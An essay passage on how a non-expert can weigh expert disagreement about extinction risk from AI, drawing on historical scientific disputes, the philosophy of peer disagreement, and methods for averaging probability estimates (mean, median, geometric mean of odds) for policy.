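Rutherford was more careful than the legend suggests. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) quote him in *Nuclear Fission* ruling out atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". Scientists in his laboratory had recently split lithium atoms by firing protons at them. Each split released a lot of energy, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the machine used far more energy than it produced. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* puts the rate at about one direct hit in a million and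 reports that Einstein compared the method to shooting in the dark at scarce birds.

Rutherford may not have been frank, either. The historian John Jenkin thinks Rutherford knew that neutrons might work and played down the idea to delay a terrible weapon, according to the physics blog Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011).

A newspaper reader at the time had little chance of working this out. In New Zealand, the Evening Star's *MARSH OF SCIENCE* (1933) reported in a single sentence that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine, and left out Rutherford's qualification. Nobody could look up Szilard's side of the argument, because he had the patent he filed in 1934 kept secret. The patent office published it in 1949.

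Even a physicist who had read the patent could reasonably have dismissed it. The historian Alex Wellerstein, on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, calls its details a confused mess. Szilard didn't know of any element that would behave as he needed. His main example relied on pairs of neutrons stuck together, which nobody had observed, and the reaction he suggested for doubling the number of neutrons would have used up energy. Wellerstein concludes that the patent described neither a bomb nor really a reactor.

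At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. This supplied what Szilard's 1933 idea had lacked, and he was unusually ready for it. Fermi gave his 10% estimate in the following months, so he was responding to this discovery and not to the 1933 idea. Physicists could soon measure how many neutrons each split released, which a chain reaction depended on. An outsider who rightly doubted atomic bombs in 1933 would have had good reason to change her mind in 1939.

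MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises a study of Szilard by Katja Grace, who also runs the Expert Survey. She found that he correctly predicted a chain reaction, a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones and its possible importance in the conflict with Germany. He was less successful at acting on these predictions. He and Einstein alerted President Roosevelt in 1939, but the committee Roosevelt set up doesn't seem to be why the American programme later sped up. MIRI is Yudkowsky's institute, so these findings make one of its own supporters' favourite stories less flattering. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) warns against using the bomb's history as a guide to other technologies, though he thinks it contains valuable hints.

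### Drifting continents and infected stomachs

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and the same fossils and rock formations are found on both sides of the Atlantic. Most of the many geologists who examined the idea rejected it, mainly because Wegener couldn't explain what moved the continents. The physicist Harold Jeffreys showed that the forces he suggested, from the tides and the Earth's rotation, were far too weak. Wegener also believed that Greenland was moving away from Europe by metres a year, but the true figure is about two centimetres.

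Wegener died in 1930. Most geologists accepted continental drift only in the 1960s, after surveys of the ocean floor showed new crust forming at underwater ridges and spreading outwards. An outsider in 1930 could have learned that the fossil evidence was impressive and that the proposed mechanism was wrong. She might also have noticed that Wegener had the support of Alexander du Toit, who knew the rocks of southern Africa as well as anyone and had gone to South America to compare them with the rocks there. It would have been reasonable for her to side with the majority, but not to be very sure that it was right.

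The bacterial theory of ulcers won acceptance much faster. Miller lists it in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* among the minority views that later became the consensus. In the early 1980s most doctors blamed ulcers on stomach acid. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, working in Perth, found a curved bacterium in nearly all their patients with ulcers of the duodenum, the first part of the intestine, and argued that it was the cause. In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of it and developed an inflamed stomach.

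That was weak evidence, as he didn't get an ulcer. A trial that he, Warren and others published in 1988 gave much stronger evidence. Within a year, ulcers came back in 21% of the patients who had got rid of the bacterium and 84% of those who hadn't. By 1994 a US expert panel was recommending antibiotics, and in 2005 the two men won a Nobel Prize. In 1984 an outsider couldn't have known that they were right, since the bacteria might merely have thrived in damaged stomachs, but she could have seen that a trial would settle the question within a few years.

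### Cold fusion and tiny machines

In March 1989 two respected chemists, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature in a jar of heavy water. Laboratories around the world rushed to repeat the experiment. Most failed, and some of the few early reports of success turned out to be mistakes. Fusion on the scale Fleischmann and Pons described should also have produced enough radiation to kill them. That November a panel for the US Department of Energy found no convincing evidence for their claim. Lewis puts the chance that cold fusion has ever occurred at about 1 in 100,000.

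An outsider who heard the chemists' announcement would have had good reasons to take it seriously, including their credentials and the fact that others could test their claim. Two months later, she would have had stronger reasons to doubt it, because fewer qualified people believed the claim as they learned more about it.

The engineer Eric Drexler's case is the most like AI. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he predicted molecule-sized machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He warned that escaped copies might consume all life on Earth, a scenario that became known as "gray goo". The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, objected that such a machine's "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to put single atoms in place. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that living cells already contain machinery that assembles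 molecules precisely. Their published exchange ended in 2003 with neither man conceding.

In 2003 an outsider could have seen that Drexler had answered his critics in detail, that he had persuaded few chemists, and that he had given no date by which his prediction could be proved wrong. A year later he and a co-author argued that useful molecular factories wouldn't need machines that copy themselves and roam freely. That made an accident unlikely, although somebody could still build such machines on purpose. Forty years after Drexler's book, nobody has.

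Bostrom and Yudkowsky both once took the danger from nanotechnology very seriously. Anyone persuaded by the argument about AI should therefore ask why the danger predicted by a similar argument about nanotechnology hasn't appeared so far. One good answer is that companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on more capable AI, and nobody ever spent anything like that on the molecular machines Drexler proposed.

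### Which marks would have helped

| Case | Had most experts examined it? | Did the dissenters answer objections? | Did qualified people come round? | Did its testable predictions succeed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Szilard, before 1939 | No | Few people knew enough to object | No | Nobody could test them yet |
| Szilard, 1939 | Yes, quickly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wegener, by 1930 | Yes | Not on the mechanism | A few | Not on Greenland's speed |
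| Marshall and Warren, by 1994 | Yes | Yes, with trials | Yes | Yes |
| Cold fusion, by late 1989 | Yes | Poorly | No, many turned away | No |
| Drexler, by 2004 | Some had | Yes | Few | They had no dates |

Knowing that most experts have examined and rejected a claim is not enough to tell whether a dissenter is right, because they did this with both continental drift, which was later accepted, and cold fusion, which was not. A dissenter's skill at answering objections is not enough either. Drexler had this skill, but as Goldman noted about debates between experts, some people are simply good at arguing.

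Successful predictions and converts among qualified people were better guides to whether a minority was right. They would have led an outsider to the right answer about ulcers, cold fusion and, from 1939, the chain reaction, but to the wrong answer about Wegener for more than thirty years. They also tend to arrive late, when a view is already gaining acceptance, so an outsider often lacks them when she most needs them. The two can overlap, as in the 1988 ulcer trial, which both confirmed a prediction and gave doctors a reason to change their minds.

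We can't use six rows about five famous disputes to estimate how common any mark is among right and wrong alarms. To do that, historians would need to choose alarms from some past period without regard to how they turned out, and check all of them for the marks.

### The same marks in the AI dispute

Some doubters may not have examined the argument, since most of the AI researchers in Field's survey barely knew the term "instrumental convergence". Counting doubters therefore gives too much weight to people who don't know the argument. But the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's paired debate studied it for weeks and hardly changed their minds, and LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor also know it well. Someone who dismisses all sceptics as uninformed is mistaken, like a heretic who complains that nobody has listened when some people have.

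Those who warn of extinction have written detailed replies to most of the well-known objections, and sceptics have written detailed replies to those, so having answered objections barely favours either side. An outsider can learn more by watching whether people change their conclusion when one of their reasons for it fails. Yudkowsky had expected progress to come from a small project, and he became no less worried when it came from huge companies. That may be reasonable, since there can be several routes to the same danger, but it would look less reasonable if no change in the expected route ever lowered his estimate of the risk. The same goes for a sceptic who was first confident that capable machines were far away and is now just as confident that people will control them.

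The best evidence in favour of the warnings is that Hinton, Bengio and a good part of the field have become more alarmed. However, they changed their minds mostly because machines became more capable, and argument alone has had little effect.

Lewis says that dissenters who think they have powerful evidence the experts lack should test it by publishing it and seeing whether the experts change their minds. If few do, the evidence was probably weaker than the dissenters thought, and blaming the result on expert bias is suspicious. By this test, the case that powerful AI is coming has done well in the past decade. The case that it will probably kill everyone has been public for just as long, and most researchers who know about it still put the probability much lower.

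The discovery of fission changed physicists' minds quickly because they could count the neutrons and work out whether a chain reaction would grow. Recent progress in AI has also supplied evidence that earlier warnings lacked. But nobody has found a measurement that would show whether people can control a much more capable system, so outsiders shouldn't expect experts to agree as quickly as physicists did in 1939.

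Both sides' predictions have a mixed record, and few of those that have come true were about whether people can keep control of AI. Wegener's example suggests some patience with errors of detail, since he was right that continents move even though he overestimated Greenland's speed by a factor of at least a hundred.

### Can we tell harmful dissent from useful dissent?

Some philosophers have looked for a way to identify dissent that damages science, which would give an outsider a reason to set it aside. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, argue that dissent from a hypothesis is harmful when all of these are true:

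- Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
- The dissenting research violates the field's established standards.
- It protects producers from risk at the expense of the public.
- The risks to producers and the risks to the public fall largely on different people.

They illustrate the middle two conditions with studies of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. About 90% of government-funded studies of low doses linked it to harm, and none of the industry-funded ones did. Bisphenol A is toxic because it resembles the hormone oestrogen, but some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen. This choice broke an accepted rule of toxicology. It made false alarms less likely, which protected the manufacturers, but it also made the studies more likely to miss a real danger to the public.

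A bad paper does little harm if scientists can ignore it. Biddle and Leuschner think that someone who attacked Einstein's theory of time with shoddy work would hardly slow physics down. But climate researchers could not ignore a flawed attack that two critics published on a well-known temperature graph. A newspaper article treated one of the critics as a modern-day Galileo, and a congressman then cited that article in a letter to Michael Mann, the graph's lead author, demanding lists of his funding sources, his computer code and much else. Mann had to hire lawyers, though he would rather have been doing research.

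The four conditions do not include motive. Industry has paid people to manufacture doubt, but scientists who want money or fame also make real discoveries, and an outsider can seldom tell whether money or fame is someone's only motive.

de Melo-Martín and Intemann, in *The Fight Against Doubt*, reply that the usual criteria for bad dissent are flawed. Miller sets out their objections to this list. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or who claim that childhood vaccines are dangerous, work against the interests of drug companies, so their dissent doesn't protect producers. Yet these are among the clearest cases of harmful dissent. The condition about standards causes trouble too, because the two sides often disagree about whether anyone has broken one. What one group discards as noise, the other regards as a signal.

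Simpler tests also exclude people science needs. Furman points out that if we ignored everyone with a financial stake, we would have to ignore Paul Offit, a leading defender of vaccine safety who has investments in the vaccine industry.

Biddle and Leuschner offered their conditions as sufficient, not necessary, so the cases they miss don't refute them. Those cases do make the list less useful, and other philosophers have tried to repair it. Paetkau (2024), in *Inductive risk and epistemically detrimental dissent in policy-relevant science*, proposes treating each condition as a matter of degree and judging them all together. *On epistemically detrimental dissent* (2017) argues that skewed research and effective publicity are essential to the harm, while severe consequences and outside agendas only make it easier to bring about.

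Miller proposes that dissent is inappropriate if it comes from a politically illegitimate process, distributes risks unfairly or uses unworkable standards of evidence. One of his examples of a bad standard comes from an industry researcher's experiments on genetically modified corn. In one experiment, nearly all the ladybirds that had eaten the corn were dead after eight days. In the next, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and concluded that the corn was safe.

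But he sees a further difficulty, because people who deny that HIV causes AIDS often think that the drugs cause it. They and their opponents therefore disagree about which policy puts patients at unfair risk. He suggests relying on whichever view is more likely to rest on knowledge, but that is what an outsider was trying to work out in the first place.

The four conditions are even harder to apply to AI. If the hypothesis is that AI could cause extinction, sceptics are the dissenters. Being wrong would be catastrophic, and much of the burden of needless rules would fall on companies, while a disaster would harm everyone. But there are no established standards for estimating the probability of extinction, so sceptics can't violate them. If the hypothesis is instead that AI is safe to develop, those who warn are the dissenters. They want to protect the public even if this burdens companies,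 so they don't meet the condition about producers, however poor their research may be. The list could therefore count careless reassurance as harmful dissent, but it would almost never count a careless alarm as such.

de Melo-Martín and Intemann also think that the usual ways of fighting bad dissent may make matters worse. As Furman describes their view, a society can tolerate a good deal of it as long as people trust mainstream scientists. Mbeki turned to the dissenters because he suspected mainstream researchers of racism. In AI, many of the people who know the most work for companies that the public already distrusts. Calling sceptics industry stooges, or those who warn a doomsday cult, is unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already think so, and it gives both groups another reason to compare themselves to Galileo.

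## Deference, one's own judgement and a final probability

An outsider who has read both sides of the AI dispute will probably have formed her own opinion. She will also have seen experts' estimates that range from almost zero to near certainty. To arrive at a probability, she has to decide how much weight to give her own judgement, how to combine estimates that differ by a factor of hundreds, and how far to trust the result.

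### Adam, Beatrice and the oak tree

Lewis defends a strong form of epistemic modesty, the practice of using other people's opinions to correct one's own. He thinks people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of one other person who can judge equally well.

In Lewis's main example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have the same information. They argue at length about whether a tree is an oak, and at the end Adam puts the chance at 80% and Beatrice at 40%. Oliver knows nothing about trees, but he knows the two are equally reliable, so his best estimate is the average, 60%. Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should move to 60% as well, because the right estimate can't depend on which of the two a person happens to be.

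Lewis argues that Adam's 80% already summarises what he knows about leaf shapes, so averaging the two figures doesn't waste that knowledge. If Adam then moved back towards 80% because of the leaves, he would be counting them twice.

People who disagree should meet halfway only if they are equally well placed to judge the question. Lewis compares a layperson to a sundial and a specialist to an atomic clock, since someone who can read the clock learns nothing more from the sundial. As a rule of thumb, he recommends finding the experts on a question and believing what they agree on, or having little confidence in any answer if they disagree. A few months of private study hardly change this. An amateur who reads up on macroeconomics and sides with one school adds one weak opinion to a dispute among professionals, and the same goes for an outsider who spends a month reading about AI.

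### Does the evidence still count?

Philosophers call the idea that equals should meet halfway the equal weight view. Elga (2006) argues in *Reflection and Disagreement* that rejecting it leads to absurdity. Suppose Adam first thinks that he and Beatrice are equally good judges of trees, but gives his own answer a 60% chance of being right whenever they disagree. After 100 disagreements, he would expect to have been right in about 60 of them. He would conclude that he was the better judge, even though nobody had checked any of their answers.

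Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher-order evidence*, objects that the equal weight view leaves out the evidence itself. Suppose the leaves and bark support a figure of 40%. Beatrice has judged well and Adam has made a mistake, so Kelly thinks she has more reason to keep her opinion than he has to keep his. The view also lets bad judgements support each other. If the evidence supports only 20% and both of them say 80%, splitting the difference leaves them at 80%, and on that view this is reasonable. Kelly thinks people should weigh both the original evidence and the fact that someone disagrees.

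He is right that two careless people don't become reasonable by comparing their views. But Beatrice may not be able to tell that she is the careful one, since Adam feels just as sure. His point is most useful to a specialist who has found a specific error in a colleague's reasoning and can show it to others. It helps an outsider much less because she can't assess most of the technical evidence.

Another objection to the equal weight view is that it applies to itself. The philosopher Brian Weatherson points out that able philosophers disagree about the view, so people who accept it seem to have a reason to doubt it. Lewis admits that only a minority of the people he would defer to share his strong view, and he asks to exempt the rule from itself, which he concedes is inelegant. Kelly, who rejects the equal weight view in *The epistemic significance of disagreement*, finds it unsettling that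 many people he respects disagree with him about disagreement, but he doesn't think this is a good reason to change his mind.

Clever friends disagree about nearly everything, so some people worry that equal weight would stop us from having opinions about anything interesting. Elga replies that two people who disagree about the main question in a tangled dispute usually disagree about many related ones, so neither has to regard the other as equally reliable on the subject. The AI dispute is tangled in this way, but this reply gives both sides an easy excuse to ignore each other, because each can treat the other's supposed mistakes on the smaller questions as proof of poor judgement.

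### Claiming to know better than the experts

People who reject an expert view often say that the experts are biased or have been wrong before. Lewis asks them, "How are you better?" If a critic shows that AI researchers forecast badly, but has no good record of her own, she has shown only that they are no better at forecasting than she is. They still know more about AI. If she shows that they are biased, she has to explain why she is less biased. Even if she can, a third group may be better placed to judge than either.

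He has a similar answer to people who think one argument settles the matter. A student in her first economics course may learn an argument against the minimum wage that seems decisive. Professional economists know that argument and still disagree about the policy, so they probably know things she doesn't. In the AI dispute, well-informed opponents have heard both "we can just switch it off" and "a superintelligence would stop us from switching it off" many times.

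Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) argues for trusting one's own judgement more often, because respected institutions can fail in predictable ways when nobody in them gains by getting the answer right. For example, he thought the Bank of Japan had kept monetary policy too tight for years. Someone who understands an institution's incentives can sometimes pick the right side without being cleverer than the people who work there. But Yudkowsky took his criticism of the bank from professional economists, so in this example he chose well between experts rather than outdoing all of them.

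Yudkowsky also attacks modesty as a general rule. Many people who are dreaming believe they are awake. Suppose that a third of the time when people believe this, they are dreaming. If you could judge yourself only as one of the people who think they are awake, you would have to accept a one in three chance that you are asleep now. But you can also use everything else you notice about being awake, even though a dreamer couldn't use it properly. Yudkowsky thinks someone who has trained herself to avoid common errors of reasoning can likewise take that training into account, even though a crank might claim the same about himself.

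The example refutes a rule that forbids people to use what they know about themselves. It does less to justify confidence about AI, because everyone has far less evidence that they reason well about extinction than that they are awake.

Yudkowsky's practical advice is milder than his attack on modesty. He recommends spending most of one's time on the question itself and some on working out who is reliable. He once spent two months writing a lesson on how to abandon failing projects, although his colleague Anna Salamon had advised improvising one and seeing what happened. The lesson failed, and he became much slower to disagree with her. Learning from such experiences is a sensible way to decide whom to trust on matters where mistakes soon become clear.

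His argument about incentives has some force in the AI dispute. Companies pay people to build AI, and donors who fear AI fund much of the research on its dangers, so few people earn a living by getting the probability right. But an outsider who distrusts both groups for this reason still has to answer Lewis's question before she replaces their judgement with her own.

### Arguments you can't answer

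Scott Alexander describes a different reason for self-doubt in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around a series of cosmic disasters, and found him completely convincing. Then he read the rebuttals, and then the replies to the rebuttals, and found each just as convincing. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, whose theories were about as persuasive as Velikovsky's but contradicted one another, so most of them had to be false. Alexander concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, and decided to believe the professors.

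If unsound arguments persuade a reader as often as sound ones, being persuaded has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change her mind. Most readers are probably a little better than that. Suppose an outsider would find the case for AI catastrophe convincing in 80% of the worlds where it is sound and 60% of those where it isn't. The ratio is 80 ÷ 60, or about 1.33, so being convinced should raise her probability that the case is sound from 10% to only about 13%. The same applies to an outsider who finds the sceptics convincing. An outsider can test herself by reading the best book or essay on each side and noticing whether each one seems right until she reads the next.

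Alexander doesn't want everyone to stop following arguments. People who act on strange but persuasive reasoning sometimes join terrible causes, but he thinks they are also the only ones who can discover that something everybody believes is wrong. His own solution also needs professors who agree, such as the historians who reject Velikovsky's claims, and AI researchers disagree about extinction.

### Choosing whom to defer to

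*Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, a post by a doctoral student who researches these risks, shows how hard deference is in practice. The student hesitates to defer to safety researchers, because worry about AI helped lead them into the field, or to other AI researchers, because many seem not to have studied the arguments they reject. The student doesn't trust their own judgement either, because it kept changing with whatever they were reading.

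The student put the chance of human-level AI within 10 to 40 years between 5% and 95%, and the chance that it would then cause a permanent catastrophe between 0.1% and 95%. Multiplying the two lowest figures gives 0.005% and multiplying the two highest gives about 90%, so modesty can leave a careful person with almost no opinion.

The post also lists what would change the student's mind, including the opinion of an expert who has clearly considered the opposing arguments, especially one who disagrees with close colleagues. Concessions are also on the list, as when a sceptic rejects the conclusion but accepts several of the claims that lead to it. The student thinks such concessions are common and raised the top of the range because of them. An outsider can often spot concessions without technical knowledge, but should look for them on both sides. Hinton, for example, concedes that his own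 figure is a guess.

Lewis accepts that choosing the right experts can become almost as hard as judging the arguments. A person needs some idea of how the catastrophe would happen to decide whether extinction is mainly a question for computer scientists or for people who study governments. As a compromise, he suggests that she use her own judgement to identify the smaller questions the answer depends on, then defer to the relevant experts on each. For AI, she would still have to choose which experts to believe about control, where they disagree most.

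### Two numbers instead of one

Deference can also distort the evidence that other people defer to. In another of Lewis's examples, Beatrice learns that Adam's estimate is 80% and moves from 40% to 60%, but Adam doesn't move. Charlie then examines the tree and privately arrives at 40%. If he averages his own figure with Adam's 80% and Beatrice's new 60%, he gets 60%, whereas the average of the three original opinions is about 53%. His average is higher because it counts Adam's opinion one and a half times, once directly and half again through Beatrice's new figure.

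To prevent this, Lewis recommends keeping two numbers. The first is how probable the claim looks from the person's own reading of the evidence, often called an impression. The second is how probable they think it is after allowing for everyone else's opinion. A researcher might say, "The arguments alone would put me at 30%, but so many good people disagree that I'd bet at 8%." Other people need the 30% to pool opinions and the 8% to know what the researcher would act on.

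Surveys of AI researchers usually ask for a single number, so we can't tell whether respondents gave their own judgement or a final probability that takes account of other people's views. If many of them had moved towards a famous colleague's estimate, averaging their answers would count that colleague's opinion many times. Pollsters could easily ask for both numbers.

Keeping two numbers also solves a problem for research. If everyone simply adopted the majority view, nobody would find out when the majority was wrong. A scientist who reports both numbers can spend years on an unpopular idea that she finds convincing and still say honestly that it will probably fail.

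### Averaging 0.1%, 5% and 25%

Suppose an outsider takes three estimates equally seriously: 0.1%, 5% and 25%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's paired debate, the sceptics began at 0.1% and the worried participants at 25%. The median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%. The debate and the survey asked about slightly different outcomes, so combining their figures is only an illustration.

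The mean is 30.1 ÷ 3, or 10.0%, and the median is 5%. A third method, the geometric mean of odds, converts each probability to odds, here 1 to 999, 1 to 19 and 1 to 3. Their product is 1 to 56,943, and its cube root is about 1 to 38.5, a probability of 2.5%. The same three opinions therefore give answers that differ by up to a factor of four, depending on the method.

The next table shows what happens when one person becomes more extreme.

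| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1%, 5%, 25% | 10.0% | 5% | 2.5% |
| One in a million, 5%, 25% | 10.0% | 5% | 0.26% |
| 0.1%, 5%, 90% | 31.7% | 5% | 7.2% |

The mean is the correct choice if one of the three people has the right probability and the outsider has no idea which. Each estimate then has a one in three chance of being right, so the overall probability of catastrophe is the mean of the three. But the mean depends mostly on the highest estimate. If a sceptic lowers an estimate a thousandfold, from one in a thousand to one in a million, the mean hardly changes.

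The geometric mean of odds does respond to that confidence. It also fits Bayes' rule better. Suppose all three people learn something that triples the odds of catastrophe. The geometric mean gives 7.2% whether the outsider combines their estimates before or after the update. The ordinary mean gives 21% if they update first and 25% if the outsider averages first. The drawback of the geometric mean is that one reckless answer can ruin the result. If anyone says 0%, the combined figure is 0% whatever the others say.

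The method has to use odds because a geometric mean of the probabilities would give 2.3% for catastrophe and 89.3% for its absence, which don't add up to 100%.

Of the three, the median is the least affected by people who exaggerate or misunderstand the question. It doesn't depend on how far the other answers are from it, so it stays at 5% even if the most worried person's answer rises from 25% to 90%.

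The choice of method has already affected published estimates. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6% and argued that "means are misleading" when people's uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. He thought the true risk was more likely than not under 3%. In the discussion of the paper, he agreed that there were fairly sound reasons to use the geometric mean of odds by default, but also a reasonable case for simple means.

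The case for the mean is strongest when someone has to act. Suppose there is a 90% chance that we live in a world where the risk is 1% and a 10% chance that we live in one where it is 50%. Bates would be right that our world is probably quite safe. But a person who doesn't know which world she is in faces a 5.9% chance of catastrophe (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50%), and she should use that figure to decide how much to spend on precautions. Knowing how the uncertainty is split between the two worlds is still useful, because it shows that research into which one we live in would be very valuable.

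None of the methods can correct an error that all the experts share. They can also fail when people hold different pieces of evidence. Lewis borrows an example from the computer scientist Hal Finney. Two people want to know whether two hidden coins both landed heads. Each has looked at a different coin, seen heads, and truthfully reported a 50% chance that both are heads. Every kind of average gives 50%, but the right answer is 100%, since either person would have said 0% after seeing tails. Averaging makes most sense when people have looked at roughly the same evidence and judged it differently, as in much of the public argument about AI.

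### When a reassuring argument may be wrong

Some estimated probabilities are so low that the chance of a mistake in the estimate matters more than the number itself. The best-known example is the Large Hadron Collider, a machine near Geneva that smashes protons together. Before it started in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole, or a "strangelet", a clump of exotic matter that might convert the whole Earth into more of the same. Practical Ethics' *These are not the probabilities you are looking for* gives a probability of about 1 in 50 million for a strangelet destroying the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist who worked on the safety question spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰.

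Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is only the chance of disaster *if the argument behind it is sound*. The full calculation is:

risk = (stated risk × chance the argument is sound) + (risk if it is unsound × chance it is unsound)

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument fails, and a 1% risk of disaster if it does, the possibility of failure alone adds a risk of 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the stated risk, which hardly affects the total. Ord and colleagues use an example in which the risk if the argument fails is only 1 in 1,000, and the total risk is still just over one in a million.

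A 1 in 1,000 chance of failure isn't especially pessimistic. The paper cites an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test to release 4 to 8 megatons, but it released 15 because they had overlooked a reaction. An analysis of an earlier collider, at Brookhaven in the United States, involved about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, which is far larger than the risk the analysis was meant to rule out.

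The Brookhaven safety case did have a flaw. It relied on the Earth having survived similar collisions, which cosmic rays cause all the time. But if such collisions destroyed planets, only people on surviving planets could make this argument. The experts missed the mistake, and the collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected it. Their new calculation put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the mistake hadn't hidden a real danger.

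Ord and colleagues allow that reassurance is possible, because a second, independent argument covers some of the cases in which the first one fails. If three independent arguments each had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. The safety report on black holes at the Large Hadron Collider used this approach. It argued that tiny black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would still be harmless, and that if both arguments were wrong, cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praised this approach but didn't think the report should settle the question.

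The correction matters much less for AI, because few people give a risk as low as one in a billion. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 is 0.38%. If their reasoning has a 10% chance of failing, and the risk in that case is 5%, the total is about 0.84%, roughly double their figure but still far below the worried experts' estimates.

The same correction lowers very high estimates, so it should be applied to Yudkowsky's estimate as well as to those of sceptics. If someone is 99% sure of extinction, an outsider might allow a 20% chance that the argument is flawed and a 10% risk of extinction if it is. The outsider's estimate is then about 81%.

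The result depends heavily on the risk if the argument fails, which is usually the hardest number to estimate. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody had much idea what this risk was for the collider. Anyone can get a frightening result by choosing a high value, so people who use the formula should say where their value came from.

### One outsider's arithmetic

Suppose Nora spends a month reading about AI and forms an impression of 30%. She then looks up the three estimates of 0.1%, 5% and 25%. If she added her own as a fourth and took the mean, she would get 15%, but that would give her month of reading as much weight as other people's careers. Instead she starts from the median of 5% and gives her impression a tenth of the weight:

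0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%

She also allows a 20% chance that all three groups have made the same mistake. She doesn't know whether it made their estimates too high or too low, so she guesses that the true risk in that case is equally likely to be 1% or 20%, which averages 10.5%. Her final figure is 0.8 × 7.5% + 0.2 × 10.5%, or about 8%.

Nora's brother Paul reads the same books but finds the sceptics more convincing, and his own impression is 1%. The same steps take him to about 6%. Their initial impressions differed by a factor of 30, but they now nearly agree because they defer to the same people. If Paul deferred only to the superforecasters and Nora only to safety researchers, they would still be far apart. In this example, the choice of experts matters much more than the outsider's own reading of the arguments.

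All the weights are invented, so Nora shouldn't tell anyone that the answer is 8.1%. She would describe what she knows more honestly by saying, "Probably a few percent, and I wouldn't be surprised by 2% or 15%."

### Are such numbers fit for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore numbers like Nora's and the experts' figures behind them. Their July 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, describes three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it. An insurer can point to thousands of similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a huge asteroid by counting small impacts and applying well-tested physics. When neither method is available, a forecaster can only offer personal judgement.

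They argue that there are no similar past cases and no reliable theory for extinction from AI. People have compared it with the extinction of animal species and with the Industrial Revolution, but we can't learn from either comparison whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. That leaves judgement, which is hard to check when the event is very rare.

They illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters. One always knows the true probability of an event. The other does too, but never gives a figure below 1%, so she exaggerates a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. To be 95% sure of seeing the first forecaster come out ahead, we would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under the Brier score. A good record on everyday questions therefore can't show that someone's estimates of very rare disasters are the right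 size. This is a strong argument against anyone who claims to know that the risk is 0.01% rather than 1%, but it applies less to the dispute between 1% and 25%, where the figures aren't so small.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that people convey much by giving these probabilities. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, put the chance of catastrophe at 15% and considered herself an optimist about technology. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if that person's estimate were about a thousandth of hers. They think forecasts of AI's abilities or economic effects can help governments, and they don't object to forecasting in general.

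Their argument is partly political. They hold that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions have to justify their probabilities. They therefore discuss why estimates might be too high, but not why they might be too low. The principle may be good, but it can't show that the risk is small.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts replies that there is no alternative to guessing. A government that speeds up a technology, or regulates it carefully, is already acting on a guess about its benefits and harms. She thinks that rough guesses from many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever happens to be in charge.

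*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that stated probabilities make people accountable, since others can see whose predictions about AI come true. That works for predictions about the next few years, but not for extinction. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding the Bayesian view of probability, which seems unfair. They say they have no objection in principle to giving a unique event a probability, but they object to basing laws on one that nobody can justify.

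Aryeh Englander makes a better criticism in a comment on the essay. He argues that uncertainty about the risk weakens the case against restricting AI development as well as the case for it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase the danger, but it is hard to see how they can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. They want policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and Englander answers that the policies should also do some good if the risk is high.

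A rough estimate can still be enough to settle some decisions. Suppose a legislator thinks compulsory outside testing of new models is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.1%, and a five-year halt only if it is above 10%. The three ways of averaging gave 2.5%, 5% and 10.0%. All three are well above 0.1%, so the legislator can support testing without knowing which is right. The legislator would need much better evidence before choosing the halt, because none of the estimates is clearly above 10%.

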